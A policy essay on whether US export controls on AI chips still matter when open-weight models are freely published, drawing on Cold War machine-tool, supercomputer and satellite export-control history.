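# Do Export Controls on Computing Power Still Matter When AI Models Are Published as Open Weights?

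## What compute controls are for, and why open weights challenge them

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI, with China as the main target. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the aim as sustaining the American lead in chips and AI "while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". These rules limit access to computing power, usually called "compute", which is measured either by the number and speed of someone's chips or by the total operations spent on a task.

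Meanwhile, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish capable models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but nobody can stop a file that is already on a public website and several thousand hard drives. Whether compute controls still achieve anything meaningful depends partly on how the law works and what a download contains, but most of all on what one wants from the controls. People who disagree about them often want different things.

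### How US export control works

Congress gave the system its current legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and grants or refuses licences.

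Those regulations centre on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an export control classification number, a description and a reason for control, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The number indicates what kind of item the entry covers. In 5D002, the entry for encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 means electronics and A means equipment. An exporter finds the item's number, checks it against the destination, and applies for a licence if that combination requires one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection.

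An applicant who is refused an export license can appeal on the ground of foreign availability, meaning that a comparable item is already on sale from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the refusal pointless. Congress has required the government to consider this since 1969. If a rival country can buy the item elsewhere, the control fails and an American firm loses the sale. Much of the current dispute over open weights is a version of this objection.

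Nearly everything of US origin is subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the list, and BIS can require a licence because of who will receive an item or how they will use it. Its best-known tool for this is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. The register's weakness is that it identifies its targets by name. BIS added the telecoms firm Huawei during the first Trump administration. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some of its research teams to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

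A rule limited to shipments out of the United States would not cover a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Shenzhen. The foreign direct product rule addresses such sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to American regulation if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant (or a major component of a plant) that is itself such a product. The exporter must then determine separately whether supplying the item to a particular user for a particular purpose requires a licence. Because chip factories across the world rely on American tools, the rule lets the US government regulate sales between two foreign companies. BIS extended it in 2020 to cover any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei, and in 2024 to a wider range of chips and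 chip-making equipment.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to explain a process to a foreign colleague if sending the same explanation to the colleague's home country would need one. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all applications, and about 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for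 everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Despite this reach, the regulations have one large exclusion, for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the regulation, they don't apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting it on an open website is enough. The two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, don't cover the weights of an AI model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a January 2025 rule created a classification for weights, 4E091, but only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and only above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. BIS never enforced it. An American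 developer can therefore take a model out of the system by publishing it, while a Chinese developer who publishes one was largely beyond the system's reach to begin with.

### What a download contains

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model, which means passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little each time. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer pays for this once and can store the resulting weights in a file.

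Using the file also takes computing power. Every question and every step of a longer task requires running the input through the weights, which is called inference. The computing power needed for inference has no natural limit, because it grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each problem.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, define open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone may download, modify and train further. They stress that publication has "no undo button". Copies persist, and a user can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a bit more. For export controls, the important point is that whoever downloads an open-weight model gets the product of someone else's training compute for free, but must still find the compute for inference.

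Data centres in most countries lack the processors for training or for advanced inference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. China has some chips of both kinds, so its supply limits how much inference it can run rather than preventing it entirely.

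A developer can also transfer ability from one model to another without access to the first model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. This works even if the other model is closed and available only through its owner's service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways around any rule that counts training operations, along with letting a finished model compute for longer over each answer. Both get more ability out of a given amount of training. However, longer computation per answer requires more chips when the model is used, so it is less useful for getting around a limit on chips than a limit on training runs.

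### Four things a control might be for

Officials most often cite delay as the purpose of compute controls. If a control makes a rival reach some level of ability a year later than it otherwise would, the value of that year depends on what the leader does with it. Success is measured in months of delay, and a single good model from the rival can look like proof of failure.

A government may care as much about the volume of computing a rival can do. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the chips, that country can serve roughly ten times as many users or set ten times as many software agents to work on weapons design, hacking or further AI research. Limiting volume would therefore constrain even a country that had matched the best American model. The November 2026 rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)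 suits this purpose well. It covers remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau justifies the rule by the danger of such companies "training or running" advanced models, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

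Criminal gangs, terrorist cells and lone people with a grudge will never train a model, so keeping dangerous capabilities from them is a different task from slowing a state. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows why by giving each group a rate, λ, at which it finds an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The chance that the group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication would add for the group at that date. With Commey's baseline rate for a sophisticated adversary, 0.95 a year, the share after one year is about 39 per cent, because such an adversary would probably have found another route anyway. For an opportunist with no other route, λ is close to zero, and publication adds nearly all of the model's usefulness. Commey assumes these rates rather than measuring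 them, but the ordering seems right. It also suggests that chip controls are a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from small groups, which need few chips and are affected only through the controls' influence on which models others train and choose to publish.

The remaining purpose of controls is to give a government information and bargaining power. It learns from licence applications who is buying what, and the November 2026 rule also obliges chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. A government can also trade restrictions for things it wants. In July 2025 BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved the sale to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.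 Some former officials objected to bargaining over national security decisions. The purposes do conflict, since a government that relaxes a control in exchange for magnets or revenue gives up some of the delay and some of the limit on volume that the control provided.

### The sceptical argument and the reply

The case against compute controls in an age of open weights is short enough to set out as premises:

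1. Whatever the best closed models can do, open-weight models can do within months.
2. A rival who downloads such a model gets what the denied chips would have given.
3. So denying the chips denies the rival little, while American firms lose sales and the rival gains a reason to build its own industry.

Several writers hold a version of this view. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to abandon export controls that miss their aims and do serious unintended harm. An essay in Lawfare treats as a fallacy the belief that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Cremean's more measured *AI Export Controls* (2025) argues that controls on AI hardware bring "limited benefits, even if implemented efficiently", and that most controls on AI software would not work, though regulators should keep the question under review.

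Commey's arithmetic shows how strong the argument is if its first premise holds. When a rival has several independent routes to a capability, their rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. If the total is 0.95 a year, the average wait is a little over twelve months. If one route, such as rented chips, contributes 0.25 a year to that total, closing it lengthens the wait to about seventeen months. But if the rival can also wait for the publication of an equivalent open-weight model, which takes four months on average and so has a rate of 3 a year, closing the rented-chip route adds only about six days, because publication accounts for most of the total rate.

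The weak assumption is independence, which Commey adopts openly to keep the mathematics tractable. Opponents of the sceptical argument deny that it holds for open-weight models from China. They argue that those models arrive quickly because their developers learn from the leaders and use chips that the controls should have kept from them (known as leakage). Stan reports in *White House* (2026) that a White House official made both charges about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, alleging that the company had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips; the head of Nvidia disagreed. If the charges are right, the four-month route in the example would also slow down once the United States closed the others, and the six-day estimate would be far too low.

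Recent reporting gives some support to the view that chips still matter to the developers of open-weight models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become twelve months or more if it loses its overseas computing access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a forecast about a complete cut-off that has not happened, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in the policy. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers under pressure from the US government, which is tightening the supply of chips, and from American companies, which are cracking down on distillation.

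The second part of the reply addresses the premise about downloads. A free model saves its user the cost of training it, but does not supply the chips needed to run it for a hundred million people or to train its successor. On this view, the controls can still limit volume even if they fail to cause delay. Khawam similarly argues that publication ends the developer's control over a model, but that export controls can still work at the right control points, the stages of a supply chain where a government can still refuse access.

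Such points may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's verdict that the chip controls have been "mostly successful", but that success is in limiting the spread of cutting-edge chips, which falls short of limiting what Chinese models can do. The leverage also depends on a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries making the best chips and the machines that produce them. The paper infers that if this concentration erodes, the leverage will shrink.

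## Machine tools and supercomputers: controls on hardware from the Cold War to the 1990s

Western control over machine tools and computers during the Cold War depended on a few friendly countries making the best ones, as leverage over chips does today. In 1949 the United States and its partners set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris to decide what could go to the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s its members were Japan and 15 NATO countries, including the United States. They kept a common list of controlled goods and technologies. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that members could also block each other's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has no such veto, so one member may sell what another has refused to sell.

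McLoughlin and Fergusson think CoCom's effect became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and its technology turned out to be poor. That is only a correlation, since a centrally planned economy might well have fallen behind without an embargo.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

CoCom relied on national ministries to check exports, and the ministries relied largely on what companies wrote on the forms. The best-known failure involved milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating tool. The more axes such a machine can move along at once, the more complicated the surfaces it can cut. CoCom banned sales of models with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc, partly because they could cut the smooth, precisely curved propellers that make submarines quieter and so harder to track.

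King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reconstructs the deal. A Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba held 50.8 per cent. The first order, in April 1981, was for four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and the design software. Four five-axis machines followed in 1983 for another $10.7 million.

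Both companies got permission from their governments by lying. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a permitted two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg said its controller was for less capable machinery and labelled it "spare parts". The nine-axis machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.

Accounts differ on how this came out. In one, an employee of the small trading firm tried to blackmail the others and then went to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out what had happened. Both may be true. Toshiba then commissioned an inquiry. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the inquiry found disguised machines, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records.

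Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, several times what the Soviet orders had brought in. A court convicted the company and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Two executives of the parent company resigned, and members of Congress called for a ban on Toshiba's products. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. These serious penalties came years after the machines had gone into use.

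It is much harder to say how much the Soviet navy gained. Some critics alleged that the machines made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba replied that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for milling propellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had an interest in saying this, but a Norwegian police report lent the claim some support. The police also suspected firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of supplying milling equipment in violation of CoCom's rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. MDWiki's *Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal* lists nine French machines with four or five axes and Kongsberg controls, sold in 1975 and 1976, three of them for the same Leningrad shipyard. It attributes the list to the Norwegian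 police, but an editor has tagged it "citation needed".

Press reports date the Toshiba deliveries to 1983 and 1984, so the machines can't explain why any submarine was already quiet before then. The propeller is also only one source of a submarine's noise, along with its pumps, gears and turbines. The Toshiba machines probably helped, but nobody has separated their contribution from that of other improvements.

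If the earlier French sales took place, they would be leakage that went on for years before anyone noticed. They would not count as foreign availability under American law, because France belonged to CoCom. CoCom had the right control point, since its members made the advanced machines, but a false model number was enough to get past it.

### Counting operations

Supercomputers were easier to keep track of at first. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two countries that made them, agreed to regulate their export jointly. For seven years they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. Some foreign buyers had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance or software that audited the machine's activity.

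In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The measure combines the speed of a computer's processors with their word length, the number of bits they handle in one operation, much as today's total processing performance does for AI chips. An official can calculate it from the hardware specification without running a program. But two machines with the same rating may perform quite differently on real work, depending on how fast data moves between processor and memory.

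The first limit was 195 MTOPS, and workstations soon passed it. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. His administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

In January 1996 the US government went further and sorted countries into four tiers. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the system. Exports to Tier 1, which covered Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included South Korea and Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers. Tier 4 countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea,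 could buy almost nothing.

This left the exporter to decide whether a Russian or Chinese customer was civilian. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of such machines rose about elevenfold. Some went without a licence to Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 machines and McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. The American government had already refused several requests to sell computers to Russia for nuclear-related work. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine. Russia refused to return the machines, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

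Congress responded by requiring exporters to give ten days' notice of any Tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS. It also required the Commerce Department to inspect every such machine after delivery. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating. China allowed no inspections until 1998, and by January 2002 the department still had about 700 to do.

Meanwhile, the limits kept rising. The table lists the limits for the countries that became Tier 3, based on GAO's reports, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

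| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS, civilian buyers) | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Joint limit with Japan |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000; Japan objected |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Advance notice required only above 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for all buyers |
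| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Other Wassenaar members stayed at 28,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the rise in the limit as nearly thousandfold over eight years, which works out at a doubling about every ten months. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so keeping the 1994 limit would have subjected ordinary desktops to export controls meant for supercomputers.

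### Why a limit per machine failed

Regulators could have dealt with faster chips alone by regularly raising the performance threshold. Clusters were a more basic problem because they use a network and software to make ordinary computers work as one large computer. The software divides a calculation into parts, sends each part to a different machine and combines the results. In the 1990s anyone could download suitable software from the internet for free.

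GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, at a time when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. The best mass-market processors then ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Twenty processors at 3,500 MTOPS add up, on paper, to 70,000, but each is an eighth of the limit and needs no licence. One Indian computing centre that advertised its clusters was on the Entity List at the time.

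But a cluster isn't as good as a single machine with the same total computing power. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found that the links between clustered workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a purpose-built parallel computer. The difference matters little when the parts of a job are independent, as in much image analysis, but a great deal in weather prediction, where each part repeatedly needs results from its neighbours. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to operate than to build.

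American officials never agreed on how much clustering weakened the controls. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made effective control impossible, whereas a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. Both positions are defensible, for different kinds of calculation. A single performance limit per machine could not distinguish between these kinds, and it did nothing to restrict calculations that divide easily among several machines.

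### The viability test

Goodman and colleagues offered a way to tell whether a limit was worth having, starting from three premises: that some important military problems need high-performance computers, that hostile countries have the skill to use them for those problems, and that governments can control the machines. The control has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and it cannot work if the third is false.

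The test compares two levels of performance. The first, *U*, is the performance of the best computer that governments cannot keep from others. A computer's size, price, numbers sold, sales channels and ease of upgrading all affect whether governments can control it. In 1994, a two-processor Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 and was easy to expand in the field towards the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million. If a hostile country builds a better computer itself, *U* is that computer's performance instead. The second level, *A*, is the minimum performance needed for a military task. A control can stop a hostile country from performing the task only while *U* is below *A*, and the control's performance limit has to lie between them.

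The study put *U* at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. One group of military tasks, including the development of acoustic sensors and some radar processing, started at about 7,000, so by 1997 no limit could protect them. A second group, including military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts, started at about 10,000. That was still above *U* in 1997, but the study projected that *U* would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Measured from 1995, the control could protect the first group for about two years and the second for perhaps two or three more.

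*U* rises as chips improve, and *A* for a given task tends to fall as programmers find more efficient methods, so the test eventually fails unless new, more demanding tasks appear. By 1995 most of the roughly 600 research and design applications that the authors plotted were already below *U*. So was the design of a basic nuclear weapon, and they wrote that the computing power needed for it "is no longer controllable". The same comparison can be made for AI if *U* includes whatever a rival can do with downloaded weights and the chips it already has.

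GAO criticized the Clinton administration for relying heavily on this study to set its 1996 limits. It objected that Goodman and colleagues had not shown with evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They had assumed that a model escapes control about two years after its release, when a second-hand market develops, and had given only a vague range, from 200 to several thousand, for how many units are too many to track. GAO's own enquiries suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of controls. The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was a Cold War concept. The dispute was partly over different questions, since GAO was asking whether someone else would sell the machines, while Goodman and colleagues had asked whether American machines would get through despite the controls.

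GAO's stronger point about *A* was that the study took its figures from American users, and that nobody in government had worked out what China or Russia would do with a faster computer. The Energy Department found in 1998 that what a country could do with one depended heavily on how much data it had from real nuclear explosions. China stood to gain most, especially under a ban on testing, while a new nuclear state could design its crude first weapons on a personal computer.

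### How much time the computer controls bought

Goodman and colleagues judged the Cold War controls on computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of a hostile country covertly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer. The most powerful machine the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million arithmetic operations a second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had peaked at 160 million. In 1998 observers still put Russia three to ten years behind the West. Nobody has shown how much of this lag the controls caused. The Soviet Union also had a weak microelectronics industry, and the economic collapse of the 1990s ended nearly all of its supercomputer projects.

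India provides better evidence of what the controls caused, though not all of it favours them. Its weather bureau received an American Cray in 1986 under safeguards that barred the country's other scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, the restrictions and the high price of foreign machines drove Indian engineers to build their own from commercially available processors. Their first supercomputer, the Param 8600, appeared in 1992. Within a few years there were more than 30 Param systems in India and five other countries, including Russia. The controls probably deprived Indian scientists of some years of access, but they also helped create a supplier outside the US-Japanese arrangement.

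With the last increase, the government made the opposite mistake and raised the limit sooner than it had to. The Bush administration justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans for one. On the test's own terms, *U* had not yet reached the new limit, and a control at the old level of 85,000 might have held for another year or more. Keeping it may have made little difference, though, since in 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them, six for China.

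## Commercial satellites under arms-export rules, 1999 to 2014

Congress tightened export controls on satellites while the government was loosening those on computers. From March 1999, American law treated every commercial satellite, and almost every part made for one, as a munition. The rule lasted fifteen years and applied to allies as well as rivals. Opponents of chip controls often cite the rule as proof that such controls hurt only the country that imposes them.

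### Three failed launches

In the early 1990s American companies built most of the world's large communications satellites, and China's Long March rockets were a cheap way to launch them. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005) describes how the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations gradually loosened export rules to keep the American space industry competitive. By 1996 commercial communications satellites had moved from the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items. Rockets stayed with the State Department because those that launch satellites have much in common with those that carry warheads.

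American companies could therefore send a satellite to China for launch but could not help China improve the rocket. The licence for Optus B2, a satellite built by Hughes, forbade "any hardware or technical assistance whatsoever" that might improve it. On 21 December 1992 the rocket carrying Optus B2 exploded 48 seconds after lift-off. Hughes assigned 27 people to investigate, and they held more than 20 days of meetings with the Chinese side. Within weeks the company's chief technologist was sure that the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during launch, had failed. He believed that it had collapsed and crushed the satellite. In January 1995 another Long March rocket destroyed another Hughes satellite, Apstar 2, and Hughes again blamed the fairing.

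Hughes wanted the fairing fixed so that it could insure later launches. The Cox Report, produced by a House select committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, found that Hughes had given China the engineering information it needed to find and correct the weakness. Hughes said that a Defense Department monitor had approved each disclosure after the first failure. The monitor doubted this, and nobody could produce full records. After the second failure, a Commerce Department official approved the disclosure, assuming that the fairing was part of the satellite rather than the rocket. He later admitted that this was a mistake.

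The third and worst failure came on 15 February 1996, when a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, tilted as it left the tower and flew into a hillside village. According to Lamb, the crash killed or injured more than a hundred people, though China at first admitted to only six deaths. A senior Loral executive assembled a committee to review China's investigation. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999) lists its members as four Loral engineers, two from Hughes and one from Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired specialists who had worked for General Dynamics, British Aerospace or the satellite operator Intelsat. The review committee met in Palo Alto and Beijing with Chinese engineers, who presented the design of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, which senses its motion. The review committee disputed the Chinese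 explanation and issued a preliminary report that identified two other possible points of failure and recommended more tests.

### Know-how as leakage

The leaks in all these cases consisted of advice. An interagency team concluded that Loral's committee might have helped China find the true cause of the 1996 failure sooner. But according to the House Select Committee, the team was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure. Engineers can apply a diagnostic method to every rocket and missile they build, whereas a repaired fairing improves only one model of rocket.

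It is less clear how much China's missiles benefited. American officials agreed that any gain from Hughes's advice would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy. China's deployed missiles had no fairings, though a future submarine-launched missile might have one. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, mentions at least three classified studies that reportedly found harm to American security. It also notes that China reported 28 consecutive successful launches after the 1996 failure. American advice may have helped, but China's engineers also had their own reasons to improve after losing three rockets in little over three years.

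The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a review Congress had ordered, supports the concern about advice. It concludes that a country gains more when foreign engineers pass on know-how directly than when it takes apart an item it already has, at least if it has not developed the capability itself. Controlling only the satellites themselves would therefore have missed most of the problem. The rules Congress chose did cover conversations, but they also covered much else.

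### What ITAR changed for a manufacturer

Congress passed the transfer in 1998, as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999, and it took effect on 15 March 1999. The scandal was enough to prompt the transfer without the Cox Report, which the committee did not approve in classified form until 30 December 1998, after the act had passed. Government documents nonetheless often describe the transfer as a result of the report. Lamb argues that a tougher rule benefited opponents of closer ties with China, State Department officials who wanted their jurisdiction back, and Republicans in conflict with President Clinton. Lamb also argues that the impeachment proceedings made it politically impossible for Clinton to resist. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003.

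The act made satellites and their parts the only dual-use items that the government had to control as munitions by law, and it took away the president's power to return them to dual-use controls. The State Department read its new mandate broadly. It required licences for components as well as whole satellites, and for basic research that the Reagan administration had exempted. Even foreign companies that had been operating American satellites in orbit for years had to apply for new agreements.

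A manufacturer also had to obtain a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before discussing technical details with a foreign customer. The average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which draws on a compulsory government survey of the industry. Companies could not take part in bids until they had the agreement. For launches outside NATO and other major allies, Defense Department monitors had to oversee the technical exchanges at the manufacturer's expense. The law fixed in advance what they would monitor, with some odd results. It required an American company to provide security in Russia for a specially made table that had held a satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket, but did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers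 about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

The most far-reaching change was to the treatment of foreign satellites with American parts. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a foreign company can usually re-export a product without an American licence if controlled American parts make up less than 25 per cent of its value. ITAR has no such threshold, so a French satellite with one small American part that had been modified for use in space needed the State Department's approval before its maker could send it to another country. That part also made the whole satellite ineligible for export to China, because the sanctions that Congress had imposed after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 barred the export of any munition there.

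The US government rarely refused licences for satellite sales to allies. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and another 4 per cent with some. Customers in those countries still had to wait months and had reason to worry about later re-export.

### How much market share the rule cost

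Claims about the damage are usually based on the fall in American market share, but the size of the fall depends on what one counts. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives three measures, shown here as the American share of the world total, in percent.

| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, commercial and government | 63 (1996–1998) | 52 | 42 |
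| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84 (1994–1998) | 79 | 65 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geosynchronous orbit only | 72 (1994–1998) | 66 | 62 |

The American share fell by 21 percentage points when measured by revenue, and by 19 when measured by the number of all commercial communications satellites. But the starting figure was raised by the large fleets of small, low-orbit satellites, such as Iridium and Globalstar, that American companies had built in the late 1990s. The last row counts only the large satellites that circle the Earth once a day, which are a better guide to how well manufacturers compete. By that count, the share fell by 10 points.

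Timing weakens the case further. A satellite takes several years to get from order to launch, so before the rule changed, customers had already ordered many of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001. Yet six of the ten points of decline in the American share came in that period, so something else must already have been pulling it down.

Several factors other than the export rule could explain the American satellite makers' losses. The telecoms boom ended soon after the rule took effect, reducing demand for satellites and launches. European governments directly funded their manufacturers' commercial products, while American government support came indirectly, through military and civil contracts. Between 2002 and 2006 European companies introduced three new basic satellite models, while American companies introduced none. Lamb adds that exchange rates were unfavourable to American exporters.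 Rockets offer a rough comparison, since they had been on the Munitions List all along. The American share of the international commercial launch market halved, from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–2006, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this mainly to price competition and the end of the low-orbit launches. American space companies could evidently lose a lot of business abroad without any change in the export rules.

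Still, in the 2007 assessment, which had responses from 202 companies and business units, firms reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to the ITAR licensing process between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue, most of which came from American customers, but it was equal to about a sixth of the roughly $14 billion in exports that the companies did make. Complying with export controls cost another $49 million a year. Compliance costs were heaviest for small suppliers, at 6 to 8 per cent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 per cent for the main contractors.

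A second government survey, reported in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), covered 3,780 organisations, of which 995 used the export control system for space products. About a third of those reported lost sales, worth between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the apparent fall in annual losses since the first survey shows little about the trend.

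Both sets of figures rest on companies' own estimates. A company that lost a contract on price may prefer to blame licensing, which would make the totals too high. But the 2007 figure leaves out the many opportunities that companies never pursued. In the later survey, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting items subject to ITAR. One turned away a Canadian satellite-parts maker that wanted to buy magnets. The customer said the magnets weren't controlled, but the seller found the rules hard to decipher and decided not to risk it.

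### "ITAR-free" satellites

Foreign manufacturers could avoid the export rules by designing out American parts. They advertised these products as "ITAR-free", and over a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said that this had affected them. Some also claimed that the European Space Agency had told European firms to find non-American suppliers and had paid for the development of competing products. For example, the makers of a French star tracker, a device that works out which way a satellite is pointing, redesigned it without American components. In the 2014 survey, 128 organisations said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors. Such competitors can sell to everyone, including American customers, and may remain after the rules are relaxed. AI controls raise the same worry, that they will encourage Chinese substitutes for American chips and lead users to turn to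 Chinese open models.

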